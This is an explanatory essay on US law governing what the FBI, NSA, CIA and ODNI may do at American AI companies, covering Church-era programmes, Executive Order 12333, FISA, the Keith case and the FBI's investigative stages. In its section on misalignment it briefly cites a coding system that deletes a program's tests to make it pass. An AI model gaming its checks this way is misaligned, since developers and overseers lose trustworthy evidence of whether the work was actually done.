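# What US law allows intelligence agencies to do inside American AI companies

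## The agencies, the rules and where they came from

US law allows intelligence agencies to investigate American AI companies, work with them and sometimes compel them, but it divides those powers among several agencies and ties most of them to a threat from abroad. The FBI deals with foreign threats inside the country. The NSA and the CIA focus on foreign intelligence, and statutes and presidential orders, many of them written after scandals in the 1970s, restrict what the two agencies may do at home and what they may do to Americans anywhere. An AI developer in San Francisco is hard to place in this division because it is an American company on American soil, but it employs foreigners, serves users in other countries and makes technology that foreign spies have good reason to want.

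DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported in June that a presidential memorandum directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, the firms that make the most capable models. A memorandum cannot give agencies a power that a statute withholds, so what they may do inside these companies depends on what older rules already permit.

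### The four agencies

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is part of the Justice Department. It is both a police force for federal crimes and the main domestic agency for countering foreign spies and terrorists.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and other signals. It also helps protect the government's most sensitive systems.

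The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, mostly from human sources, and carries out covert action when the President orders it. The National Security Act of 1947, which created the agency, denied it police powers and any internal security role.

The Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004, heads the group of agencies known as the intelligence community and advises the President. The Director sets priorities and rules for sharing information but runs no spies or wiretaps.

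*Executive Order 12333* (1981), the presidential order that assigns each agency its mission, divides some of the work by geography. Inside the United States, the FBI director coordinates counterintelligence (work against foreign spying and sabotage) and the secret use of human sources, while the CIA director coordinates both abroad.

### Three programmes from before the reforms

A version of this division existed long before the 1970s. The CIA had its statutory ban from the start, and the NSA's internal policy excluded communications that began and ended inside the country. Both agencies still spent years collecting information about Americans.

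**CHAOS.** In the summer of 1967, amid riots in American cities and a growing movement against the Vietnam War, President Johnson pressed the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to find out whether foreigners were behind the unrest. In August the CIA set up a small unit to investigate, and its work later became known as Operation CHAOS. The unit compiled some 13,000 files, including 7,200 on American citizens, and a computer index of more than 300,000 people and organisations, according to *Special Operations Group*, a chapter of the report by the Rockefeller Commission, which investigated the CIA on President Ford's orders in 1975. The unit also sent over 3,000 memoranda to the FBI.

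Its analysts never found what the White House was looking for. A November 1967 study found little evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement and no significant foreign money. Reports in 1969, 1970 and 1971 reached much the same conclusions. Two Presidents and their staffs responded by asking the CIA to explain the gaps in its coverage and assign more people to the work, and the unit grew to 52 staff.

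The Rockefeller Commission put part of the blame on the assignment itself. To find out whether a foreign government was steering an American group, the CIA first had to learn who belonged to the group and whom they dealt with, so it accumulated many files on Americans. The commission's extreme example was the file on Grove Press, which the CIA opened because Grove had published a book by Kim Philby, a Soviet spy inside British intelligence. Grove had also been behind a sexually explicit film, and CIA analysts ended up collecting reviews of it.

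The commission accepted that the CIA could properly gather intelligence abroad about foreign influence on American dissidents, but it concluded that some of the operation's domestic activity broke the law. The CIA had built up far more material on Americans than it needed to assess that influence, and on three occasions it had used agents to collect purely domestic information inside the United States. When Helms sent Henry Kissinger a paper on student radicals in February 1969, he warned in the covering note that its section on American students fell outside the CIA's charter. The commission found no sign that anyone had asked the CIA's General Counsel about the operation, which the agency closed in March 1974.

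**SHAMROCK** is the closest of the three programmes to the situation of an AI company today, because private firms handed over the data voluntarily. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. The committee, a Senate body chaired by Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to international telegrams. In August 1945 two representatives of the Army's signals intelligence service went to New York to arrange for that access to continue in peacetime. An official at ITT refused. A vice president at Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the arrangement illegal. The Army representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse, and ITT's president agreed on the same condition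 as Western Union. RCA's president was also willing to take part, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The executives were apparently ready to ignore that advice if the Attorney General would protect the companies from the consequences. The programme began within weeks, although the committee found no document proving that he had promised to do so.

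The companies were still nervous two years later. In December 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but added that he could not bind his successors. The following June his office tried to get Congress to loosen the secrecy rules in the Communications Act, which would have made the programme lawful. The attempt failed, and the government kept receiving the telegrams until May 1975.

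The Army had wanted the messages of foreign governments, but RCA and ITT supplied virtually all the international traffic they carried. The NSA later took over the programme. When the companies moved to magnetic tape in the 1960s, it could copy the tapes and sort them electronically, which let it pick out the telegrams of named Americans. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The NSA never told the companies that it was reading and circulating Americans' messages, and the Church Committee found no sign that the companies had ever asked for an assurance that it was not.

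The committee thought the practice appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, because the NSA never obtained a warrant. It was less sure that the practice violated the Communications Act, which forbade carriers to divulge messages but might not have applied to foreign intelligence collection. The companies' agreement did not settle the matter, because they could not consent on behalf of the customers who sent the telegrams.

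**MINARET.** The NSA also kept watch lists of names and phrases, which its analysts used to pick out messages of interest from the international traffic they were already intercepting. Most of the names were foreign throughout. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA for evidence that foreign governments were controlling American "peace" and "Black Power" groups, and other agencies began sending it the names of Americans. About 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list between 1967 and 1973, and the FBI supplied roughly 950 of them.

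In July 1969 the NSA gave the activity a charter and a codename, MINARET. The charter covered the original purpose, foreign attempts to influence American groups. It also covered American groups whose activities might lead to civil disturbances, so within two years of its start the programme no longer required a foreign connection. The Church Committee counted about 2,000 reports from 1969 onward (the NSA had destroyed the earlier material). Like the CIA's analysts before it, the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the dissidents. With unusual secrecy, the NSA kept its own name off the reports. According to the committee, the agency did so because Americans were involved, not because of the messages' content, which was mostly personal and harmless.

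A parallel list for drug cases began when the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to calls from a few public telephones in New York but concluded that it could not lawfully tap them. It asked the NSA to monitor the international links that carried the calls instead, which gave the government access to calls from cities all over the country. The CIA helped for a few months but withdrew in February 1973 because it decided that this was police work. The NSA ended the activity that June.

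### From the Church Committee to Order 12333

The committee found very little law governing all this. President Truman had set up the NSA in 1952 with a Top Secret directive, and Congress had never written it a charter. The agency's General Counsel told the committee that no statute limited its interception work and that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when it intercepted Americans' international communications for foreign intelligence. The Supreme Court had ruled in the *Keith* case in 1972 that the government needs a warrant to wiretap purely domestic groups for national security reasons, but it left open the rule for foreign powers and their agents.

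The Church Committee published *Foreign and Military Intelligence*, the first volume of its final report, in April 1976. The committee's volume on the NSA listed several questions for Congress, including whether to bar the agency from using its foreign intelligence powers at home and whether to require a warrant before it targeted Americans' international messages.

Congress addressed some of them in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). With some exceptions, the government now needs an order from the FISA Court, a special court that sits in secret, before it conducts electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. To obtain an ordinary order, the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The agencies had assumed such a link when they compiled watch lists in the 1960s, but failed to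 find it.

Congress never passed the full charter the committee wanted for the agencies, so Presidents wrote most of the remaining rules. Ford issued the first order in 1976. Carter (1978) replaced it with the longer *Executive Order 12036*. This order allowed the CIA to do counterintelligence work inside the United States only in coordination with the FBI and with the Attorney General's approval, and barred it from acting as an internal security service. One part of the order set out restrictions, including rules on secretly joining American organisations and collecting nonpublic information.

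President Reagan replaced Carter's order in December 1981 with Executive Order 12333, which is still in force. It kept the structure of Carter's order, with missions first and restrictions after. President George W. Bush amended it in 2003, 2004 and 2008. The 2008 amendment, the most extensive, rewrote the first part around the new Director of National Intelligence but left the restrictions on collecting information about Americans largely unchanged. Those restrictions therefore date mainly from 1981, and much of their content comes from Carter's 1978 order.

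### Which rule outranks which

Four layers of rules apply to anything an intelligence agency does at an American company, and each layer must conform to those above it.

| Layer | Examples | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment on searches; the First Amendment on speech and association | Congress and the states together, by amendment; the courts, by interpretation |
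| Statute | The National Security Act of 1947; FISA | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto |
| Executive order | Executive Order 12333 | The President alone |
| Attorney General procedures | Each agency's detailed rules for handling information about Americans | The head of the agency, with the Attorney General's approval |

SHAMROCK illustrates the ranking. Forrestal could promise the telegraph companies that the administration then in office would not prosecute them, but neither he nor the President could repeal the Communications Act, so his office went to Congress. One long-running dispute concerns the top of the table. Presidents of both parties have claimed that the Constitution gives them some power to gather foreign intelligence that no statute can take away, and the Supreme Court has never said how far that power extends.

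A limit's place in the table strongly affects how long it is likely to last. A statute is hard to amend or repeal, but it can lapse if Congress gave it an expiry date and does not renew it. Section 702 of FISA, under which the government made US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, lapsed this way in 2026. Rules in the lower layers can change quickly and with little publicity. ProPublica's *Trump Administration Moves to Allow Intelligence Agencies Easier Access* describes officials loosening decades-old controls on giving law enforcement files to the CIA and other intelligence agencies, with almost no notice to Congress. The administration says the changes are lawful. Several of the limits that matter most to an AI company are in these lower layers, and a President can revise the executive order without anyone else's approval.

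### Who counts as a US person

Most of the restrictions protect "US persons". The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, groups made up mostly of these people, and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them.

Protecting companies as well as citizens was a choice. The Church Committee noted that the NSA usually removed the names of Americans, including companies, from its reports, and questioned whether a business deserved the same privacy as a citizen. For example, if an intercepted message revealed that an American executive was negotiating to sell a foreign government large quantities of a crucial material, should US officials be able to learn which company it was? The executive order classes both corporations and citizens as "US persons", and the detailed procedures set out when an agency may collect, keep or reveal a company's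 name.

An AI developer incorporated in Delaware is therefore a US person, even if it has foreign shareholders or a foreign chief executive. An engineer there with a green card is also a US person, but a colleague on a temporary work visa is not. A subsidiary incorporated in London is not a US person, even if the American parent owns all of it. An American who uses the company's chatbot in Berlin is still a US person, while a German who uses it there is not. The model is the company's property and is not a person under these rules.

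An agency can collect information about a US person, but it needs a reason that the rules recognise and must follow tighter procedures afterwards. Someone who is not a US person can still have protection, because location matters as well as nationality. The engineer on the work visa lives in California, so FISA and the Fourth Amendment apply if an agency wants to tap her phone there. A 2022 order by President Biden also placed some limits on how the agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad.

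An agency can therefore rarely treat an AI company as a single target. One server may hold chat logs from both Americans and foreigners, in a system belonging to a US person, with no reliable sign of which users are American.

### Misalignment, and the order of the questions

The rules above were developed to deal with spies, terrorists and foreign governments, but an AI company can also have a dangerous problem that involves none of them. One such problem is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. For example, a developer might tell a coding system to make a program pass its tests and find that the system deleted the tests.

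An AI system that deletes a test is a nuisance, but the same tendency in a far more capable system with access to other people's computers could threaten national security. The agencies have technical skills that might help a developer or regulator catch it. However, no foreign government, organisation or person may be involved, and officials may not know that at the outset. A model's strange behaviour could come from sabotage by a foreign service or from a flaw in training, and officials would have to look closely at an American company to tell the difference. The CIA faced a similar difficulty in 1967, and it kept looking for foreign involvement long after the evidence suggested there was none.

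A lawyer who had to judge whether an agency may do a particular thing at an AI developer would take the questions in roughly this order:

1. Which agency is acting, and for what purpose? The FBI may do things at home that the NSA and the CIA may not.
2. Is there a foreign connection, and how much evidence of one does the agency need before it starts?
3. Does the company agree? If it does, whose information is it agreeing to share?
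4. If the company refuses, can the government compel it, and does that take a court order?
5. Do the people at the company know that the agency is there, or is it using a secret source or an employee who hides the affiliation?
6. What may the agency do with the information afterwards: how long may it keep it, who may search it, and which other agencies may see it?

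## Which agency may act, and whether the purpose is foreign

The same act can be lawful for one agency and unlawful for another. If an employee of an AI developer seems to be selling secrets to a foreign government, the FBI can work with a federal prosecutor to subpoena the company's access logs, but the CIA cannot, no matter how strong its evidence is. A lawyer therefore asks first which agency is acting and for what purpose, and then what the company has agreed to do or can be compelled to do.

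### The CIA's statutory bar

The CIA's oldest limit comes from the National Security Act of 1947. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency* (section 3036 of title 50), makes the Director responsible for collecting intelligence "through human sources and by other appropriate means", but gives the Director "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Congress has barely changed the wording of this limit since 1947, as the original text reprinted by the Rockefeller Commission shows, except that it now applies to the Director instead of "the Agency".

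Most of this is easy to apply to an AI company. A CIA officer cannot arrest an engineer, order the company to hand over records or run a criminal investigation. "Internal security functions" is harder to apply because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) for the same chapter do not define the phrase. A natural reading is watching people inside the country for threats to the state, which would include screening a developer's staff for disloyalty. The phrase less clearly covers a CIA analyst who comes across an American employee's name while reading a foreign service's reports about the developer. Order 12333 lets the CIA do counterintelligence work as long as it performs no internal security functions within the United States, so the order evidently treats the two as separable.

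Despite the bar, the CIA can have offices in American cities, buy software from American firms and talk to Americans who are willing. However, the Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis* concluded that while Congress had given the CIA broad powers, all its functions "must relate in some way to foreign intelligence". Visiting an AI developer to ask about a rival laboratory in Beijing would meet that requirement, but visiting to ask how the developer vets its own staff probably would not, unless the developer worked for the CIA.

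### The missions in Order 12333

The statutory bar applies only to the CIA. *Executive Order 12333* covers all the intelligence agencies, and section 1.7 lists what each is for.

The CIA collects foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, secretly if necessary. It also deals with foreign intelligence services and carries out covert action.

The NSA collects and processes signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes. Other agencies may do signals intelligence work only if the Secretary of Defense delegates it to them. The NSA's director is also the National Manager for National Security Systems, but that role covers the government's sensitive systems, which would not normally include an AI developer's own network.

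The FBI's intelligence staff collect foreign intelligence and counterintelligence under the Attorney General's supervision, and their part of section 1.7 does not bar them from internal security work. The FBI is also a police force, and section 2.2 does not restrict any agency's authorised law enforcement work. The FBI can therefore continue a case on a different legal basis if a suspected spy turns out to be an ordinary thief.

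The intelligence offices of the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury may collect information only openly or from public sources. The same restriction applies to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which June's presidential memorandum directed to build relationships with frontier AI companies. Its staff can meet a company's executives and read whatever the company gives them, but section 1.7 gives them no authority to run a secret source inside the company. The armed services' counterintelligence units may secretly collect information on defence-related subjects.

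These missions overlap, so section 1.3 makes the FBI director the coordinator inside the United States for both counterintelligence activities and the secret collection of foreign intelligence "through human sources or through human-enabled means". The order does not define "human-enabled means", but the phrase presumably covers someone who plants a device or copies a hard drive for an agency. The Attorney General must approve the policies for this coordination.

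The FBI coordinates secret collection and counterintelligence work inside the country, but it is not the only agency that may do it. Section 1.5 requires the heads of departments and agencies to inform the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence of any such work they have not coordinated with the FBI, so the drafters must have expected some. The coordination clause, in section 1.3, does not cover open collection of foreign intelligence. If a CIA officer identifies herself as one at a conference in San Francisco and asks an American researcher what a foreign laboratory is working on, section 1.3 does not require the FBI to coordinate the conversation.

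### What the two definitions leave out

The missions depend heavily on the meaning of "foreign intelligence" and "counterintelligence". *Executive Order 12333* defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations or persons, or of international terrorists. The definition in the U.S. Code is almost identical.

This definition is very wide. The information need not be secret, important or related to a threat. "Foreign persons" includes private individuals, so the definition, read literally, covers a German student's questions to a chatbot about her thesis. An AI developer with users in many countries unintentionally stores a great deal of such information.

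The definition leaves out information that is only about Americans, such as how well a Delaware company's newest model can write malicious code, however important that is to national security. Foreign intelligence does include how well a Chinese company's model can write such code, and a Chinese ministry's plan to copy the American model. A single document can contain both kinds of information. A foreign service's assessment of the Delaware company, for example, reveals what the service knows and also describes the company.

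The Delaware company's London subsidiary is not a US person. The order does not define "foreign organization", but a company incorporated and run in London is plausibly one. If so, an agency could treat information about the London office's work as foreign intelligence, even though the staff there may be working on the same models as their colleagues in California.

Counterintelligence includes taking action as well as gathering information. The order's definition covers work to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, sabotage, assassination and other intelligence activities. The definition in the U.S. Code lists only "protect against". The order's longer list makes explicit that an agency may feed a spy false documents or turn him against his employers, as well as keep him out of the building.

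In both versions, someone must commit the hostile act for a foreign government, organisation or person, or for international terrorists. If a foreign company steals an American model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for its own profit, stopping it can count as counterintelligence even though no foreign government is involved. The definition excludes an American employee who steals the weights to start his own firm, an administrator who wrecks a training run out of spite, and accidents. The FBI can investigate the employee and the administrator for crimes, but the NSA and the CIA have no counterintelligence mission to pursue either of them.

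Neither definition sets a standard of proof. An agency has to judge whether something is foreign before it has investigated, and a burst of odd log-ins at three in the morning could come from a foreign intelligence service or from an engineer working late. The FBI's own guidelines and the rules on intrusive techniques contain firmer tests.

### Collecting information about US persons

An agency with a foreign purpose still has to comply with section 2.3 of *Executive Order 12333* before it collects information about US persons, and the AI company is one of them. The section starts with a general ban: an agency may collect, keep or pass on information about a US person only under its Attorney General procedures. It then lists the kinds of information that those procedures must allow:

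- public information, and information that the person concerned agrees to provide;
- foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including information about companies;
- information from a lawful investigation of foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, international drug or international terrorism matters;
- information needed to protect the safety of people or organisations;
- information needed to protect intelligence sources, methods and activities from disclosure;
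- information about potential sources or contacts, to judge whether they are suitable or credible;
- information from a lawful personnel, physical or communications security investigation;
- information from overhead reconnaissance, such as satellite images, that is not directed at specific US persons;
- information an agency comes across incidentally that may point to a crime;
- information needed for administration.

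The list is broad. The entry on companies, for instance, lets an agency record that an American developer has sold computing time to a foreign ministry, because the sale reveals something about the ministry. Several other entries mention nothing foreign. However, the procedures must be consistent with the authorities in the first part of the order, which sets out the agencies' missions. So the list governs what information an agency may gather and hold while carrying out its missions, and does not give the NSA or the CIA new ones.

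The entry on foreign intelligence also limits which agencies may collect it inside the United States. If the intelligence is "not otherwise obtainable", the FBI collects it. Other agencies may also do so when they seek "significant foreign intelligence", but they may not collect it "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons".

That last condition may be the most important sentence in the order for an AI developer. The company's training runs, safety tests and dealings with American customers are all domestic activities of a US person, so neither the NSA nor the CIA may collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about them.

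The condition depends on the agency's purpose, though, so an agency pursuing a foreign intelligence service can lawfully learn a lot about an American company along the way. The order does not cover cases where an agency has two purposes, and it does not define "domestic activities" or "significant". If the rule had existed in 1967, the CIA could have argued that the purpose of Operation CHAOS was to find foreign influence and that its files on American citizens were a by-product.

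The condition also refers only to the collection of foreign intelligence. Since the order defines counterintelligence separately, a literal reader could conclude that the condition does not restrict counterintelligence work. The main restraints on the CIA's counterintelligence work inside the United States would then be the FBI's coordinating role and the statutory ban on internal security functions.

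A separate rule covers information needed to protect sources and methods. Inside the United States, only the FBI may collect it, except that other intelligence agencies may also collect it about intelligence agencies' employees and contractors, the contractors' employees, and applicants. An AI developer that sells its model to the CIA or the NSA becomes an intelligence contractor, so the exception, read literally, covers all its employees, including those who have never worked on the government contract. The agency would still have to show that it needed the information to prevent a disclosure.

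### Which techniques each agency may use

Section 2.4 requires agencies to use "the least intrusive collection techniques feasible" when they operate inside the United States or against US persons abroad. For example, an agency that could get an answer by asking the company should do that before using a wiretap.

An agency needs Attorney General procedures that cover the technique before it can use electronic surveillance, searches without consent or physical surveillance (following or watching someone). Section 2.4 also rules out some of these techniques for some agencies inside the United States.

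| Agency | Electronic surveillance | Physical search without consent | Physical surveillance of a US person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | No specific bar; Attorney General procedures and FISA apply | No specific bar; Attorney General procedures and FISA apply | No specific bar; Attorney General procedures apply |
| NSA | No specific bar; Attorney General procedures and FISA apply | Barred | Barred, except for intelligence employees, contractors, contractors' employees and applicants, and for military personnel in non-intelligence posts |
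| CIA | Barred, except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance | Barred, except for the personal property of people who are not US persons, if the CIA lawfully has it | Barred, with the same exceptions as for the NSA |
| Armed services' counterintelligence units | No specific bar; Attorney General procedures and FISA apply | Barred, except against military personnel when a commander finds probable cause to believe they are agents of a foreign power | Barred, with the same exceptions as for the NSA |

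Section 2.4 bars the CIA from following an AI developer's employees who are US persons, unless the developer has a contract with an intelligence agency.

Only some of these limits depend on nationality. The CIA may not tap anyone's phone in San Francisco, but the ban on following people protects only US persons. Section 2.4 would therefore not stop the CIA from tailing an engineer on a temporary work visa in the city. The ban on internal security functions might, and the FBI would have to coordinate the operation if it was counterintelligence.

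The order also defines electronic surveillance narrowly, as acquiring a private electronic communication without the consent of any party to it. If an engineer lets an FBI agent read the messages a stranger sends her, the agent is not conducting electronic surveillance under the order, even though the stranger is unaware of it.

Section 2.12 forbids an agency from asking anyone else to do what the order prohibits, so the CIA may not ask a developer's security guards to search an employee's desk.

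Section 2.5 adds a test for any technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case. Each time, the Attorney General must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and must comply with FISA. The order gives the Attorney General no power to approve such a technique for intelligence purposes against an American with no foreign ties. The Supreme Court had made a similar distinction nine years before President Reagan signed the order.

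### The *Keith* decision

The case began when the government charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them, Plamondon, with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The defendants asked the government to disclose any electronic surveillance of them. Attorney General John Mitchell admitted that agents had overheard Plamondon on wiretaps, which Mitchell had approved without going to a judge. He stated that their purpose was to protect the country from "domestic organizations" that were trying to attack and undermine the government.

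The trial judge, Damon Keith, ruled that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment and ordered the government to disclose the conversations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling without dissent in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called *Keith* after the judge.

The government had argued that warrant rules were made for criminal investigations and did not suit the long, open-ended work of gathering intelligence. It also argued that judges lacked the knowledge to assess national security threats, and that telling them about operations would cause leaks.

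Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the Court's opinion, thought these arguments had some practical force but rejected them. Judges regularly dealt with difficult questions, he wrote, and they already handled secret wiretap applications in espionage and sabotage cases. If a threat was too subtle for senior officials to explain to a judge, there was reason to doubt that they had probable cause. Powell also worried that the vagueness of "domestic security" tempted officials to watch people whose politics they disliked. He accepted that surveillance of Plamondon might well have been reasonable, but the executive branch could not be the only judge of that. It needed a court's approval beforehand.

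The U.S. Supreme Court deliberately kept its ruling narrow, expressing no opinion on surveillance of "foreign powers or their agents". It described a domestic organisation as a group "composed of citizens of the United States" that has no significant connection with a foreign power. Powell admitted that this definition was less than precise and that there would be hard cases in which domestic groups and foreign agents worked together to some degree.

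An AI developer does not fit that description neatly, since many of its engineers may be foreign citizens. But employing foreign citizens does not by itself give a company a significant connection with a foreign government. The Court is very unlikely to let officials tap a Californian company's phones without a warrant just because of whom it employs.

In *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap a domestic organisation that is neither an agent of a foreign power nor working with one. The government had wiretapped the Jewish Defense League, an American group, without a warrant, on the grounds that the group's activities affected foreign affairs. The Supreme Court declined to review the case. By the same reasoning, the government would need a warrant to wiretap an AI developer that has no foreign ties, even if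 its models affect the balance of power between countries.

Powell suggested that Congress could write special rules for domestic security warrants, perhaps with a designated court and a different standard of probable cause. In 1978 Congress created a special court through FISA, but only for foreign intelligence. FISA has no equivalent for purely domestic threats, so to wiretap an American saboteur with no foreign ties, the government has to use the ordinary criminal wiretap law.

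*Keith* was about wiretaps. It does not require a warrant before an official interviews an employee or reads a published paper.

### A foreign service approaches an engineer

Suppose an American engineer at an AI developer in San Francisco gets a message from a recruiter who claims to work for an overseas consultancy. He offers her $5,000 for a short paper on how the company links its chips together. A week later, he asks whether she could attach some internal documents. She reports this to the company's security team, which suspects that a foreign intelligence service is behind the offer.

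An attempt by a foreign intelligence service to buy a company's secrets is espionage, so investigating it is counterintelligence. Information about the service's plans is also foreign intelligence. The missions of the FBI, the NSA and the CIA therefore all cover the case.

The FBI has the most freedom to act. Its agents can interview the engineer, ask the company for records and find out whether the recruiter has contacted anyone else. If she agrees, they can read his messages as they arrive and help her keep the conversation going. They can also follow her if they doubt her story. But to tap her phone without her consent to gather foreign intelligence, they ordinarily need an order from the FISA Court. The court must find probable cause to believe that she is an agent of a foreign power, and receiving an offer from a spy does not make her an agent.

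The FBI needs the other agencies when an investigation extends abroad. To use a secret source in the consultancy's head office, it has to coordinate with the CIA director. Collecting the foreign service's communications overseas is signals intelligence, so the FBI must turn to the NSA unless the Secretary of Defense has delegated the work.

The NSA can look for the recruiter's communications with his superiors abroad, which might reveal what they want and who else they have approached. If the engineer's name comes up, the information is counterintelligence and the NSA can keep it under its Attorney General procedures. But it may not follow her or search her office. It also may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about her life in San Francisco.

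Now suppose an intercepted message shows that a second employee has already sold documents to the foreign service. Section 1.6 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to report possible violations of certain federal criminal laws to the Attorney General, under procedures that specify which laws. These presumably include the laws against espionage. The FBI and prosecutors then handle the case against the second employee. Under section 2.6, the NSA can still provide them with equipment and technical knowledge, or with help from its own experts if its general counsel approves.

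Most of the CIA's work would be abroad. It could investigate who owns the consultancy, try to recruit someone inside the foreign service and ask friendly governments whether they have seen similar approaches. In coordination with the FBI, a CIA officer in San Francisco could ask the engineer what the recruiter wanted to know, since the answer would reveal the foreign service's intentions. The officer should not ask the engineer's colleagues whether she is in debt or angry with her manager. Those questions concern her domestic life, and deciding whether an American employee can be trusted looks very much like an internal security function.

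There is an exception if the CIA reasonably believes that the engineer could become a source. Section 2.3 then lets it collect information to judge her suitability, and it would want to know about her debts and grudges. The CIA could use this exception as an excuse to investigate her. But if it then wanted to use her against the foreign service inside the United States, that would be counterintelligence work, which the FBI coordinates. And whenever the case requires a subpoena, a search of her office, a wiretap in San Francisco or an arrest, the CIA has to hand over to the FBI.

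If she flies to Lisbon to meet the recruiter, the CIA director takes over coordinating secret human-source collection and counterintelligence there. As a US person, she still has some protection. CIA officers may follow her to collect foreign intelligence only if they seek significant information that they could not reasonably get another way. To tap her phone there for intelligence purposes, the government would still have to comply with FISA and show probable cause that she is an agent of a foreign power.

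But the consultancy may not exist, and the recruiter may be in Texas, working for an American competitor. Once officials establish this, the NSA and the CIA no longer have a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence reason to collect anything and must stop. The FBI can continue because stealing trade secrets is a crime, but it would need criminal warrants for any wiretaps. Only the FBI can pursue both versions of the case, which is a good reason for it to lead while nobody knows which is true.

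## How the FBI investigates inside an AI company

The FBI can start looking into a suspicious recruiter before it knows whether he is a spy, a business rival or a crank. *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, which the Justice Department issued in 2008, divide this work into assessments, preliminary investigations and full investigations. Each stage requires a stronger factual basis than the one before it and permits more intrusive techniques.

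The guidelines cover federal crimes, threats to national security and foreign intelligence, and agents do not have to assign a case to just one of these categories. If a developer's files appear on an unknown person's server, the FBI can open a single investigation before it knows who took them. Threats to national security include international terrorism, foreign computer intrusion, and spying or sabotage for a foreign power, organisation or person. The Attorney General can add other matters that are consistent with Order 12333.

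### The three stages

| Stage | Facts required | Time limit | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose, but no particular facts | None in the guidelines | Interviews, public and government records, records the company volunteers, informants, watching people in public |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a crime or national security threat may exist, or that someone may be its target | Six months, which senior officials can extend | All of the above, plus subpoenas for records, undercover operations, polygraphs and recording with a participant's consent |
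| Full investigation | Facts an agent can state that reasonably indicate such a crime, threat or target | None | All lawful techniques, including wiretaps and searches with a court order |

Under the guidelines, the FBI should not wait for a tip before protecting organisations that would make "attractive targets for terrorism or espionage". An AI developer fits that description. An assessment has no factual threshold, so agents could open one into how a foreign service might get into the company without any evidence that one had tried. They could interview the security staff, look up who owns a supplier, recruit an informant or follow an engineer in public. But agents can compel very little during an assessment. They can use a grand jury subpoena to find out who holds a phone or email account, but they rely on the company to provide its other records voluntarily.

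The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 to 2024, according to *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. In the category that covers leads about possible crimes and threats, about 14% became investigations. That rate could mean that agents ruled out weak tips with little effort, or that they looked into a lot of people who had done nothing wrong. GAO also found that the FBI relied on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules, and the FBI accepted that this probably led to an undercount. The Justice Department audits each field office's national security work only about once every four years.

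In the earlier example, the engineer's report about the recruiter would let the FBI open a preliminary investigation with a supervisor's approval, because an allegation that someone may be a target is enough. Agents could then subpoena the recruiter's bank records or, with the engineer's consent, record her calls with him. They could also use national security letters, which demand certain records without a judge's approval. They could obtain stored emails, though they would usually need a warrant to read the contents. They would need a full investigation to tap a phone, hide a microphone or search a home.

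A full investigation needs an "articulable factual basis", meaning facts an agent can state that reasonably point to a crime, a threat or a target. This is a lower standard than probable cause. Once a full investigation is open, agents can apply for a wiretap, but a judge must still find probable cause. If the case concerns a US person and a threat to national security, the FBI must tell the Justice Department's National Security Division within 30 days.

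The FBI can also open a full investigation without suspecting anyone, to collect foreign intelligence that the government has formally requested. For instance, if officials wanted to know how a foreign ministry was buying computing power, agents could approach an American AI company that had sold it some. A senior official would have to approve the investigation, and agents should deal with US persons "openly and consensually" where practicable, unless the intelligence concerns crimes or threats to national security.

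As under Order 12333, agents should use the least intrusive feasible technique at every stage. They may not investigate a US person solely to monitor speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. For example, they may not open a file on an engineer just because she wrote blog posts against export controls. However, the guidelines are internal rules, and the FBI's most senior officials can approve departures from them. The engineer could not sue the FBI merely for breaking the guidelines; she would have to show that agents had violated a statute or the Constitution.

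### A FISA order or a criminal warrant

To tap an engineer's phone without her consent, agents can normally seek either an individual order under FISA or a criminal wiretap order. The FISA option depends on whether she counts as an "agent of a foreign power", and the statute defines both "agent" and "foreign power".

Under FISA, a "foreign power" can be a foreign government, an international terrorist group or an organisation that a foreign government directs and controls. A state-run laboratory in Beijing would probably qualify, but a private company there probably would not. FISA is narrower in this respect than Order 12333's definition of counterintelligence. If an engineer sells model weights to a private foreign firm that no government controls, the FBI would have to use criminal law to tap her phone.

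The definition of an "agent of a foreign power" is narrower for US persons, who include green card holders. Someone who is not a US person can qualify by working as an officer or employee of a foreign power, even without evidence of a crime. A US person generally has to act knowingly, and in a way that involves or may involve a crime. An engineer with a green card therefore has more protection than a colleague on a work visa. The ground most relevant to an AI company is secretly gathering intelligence for a foreign power, though the definition also covers sabotage and terrorism.

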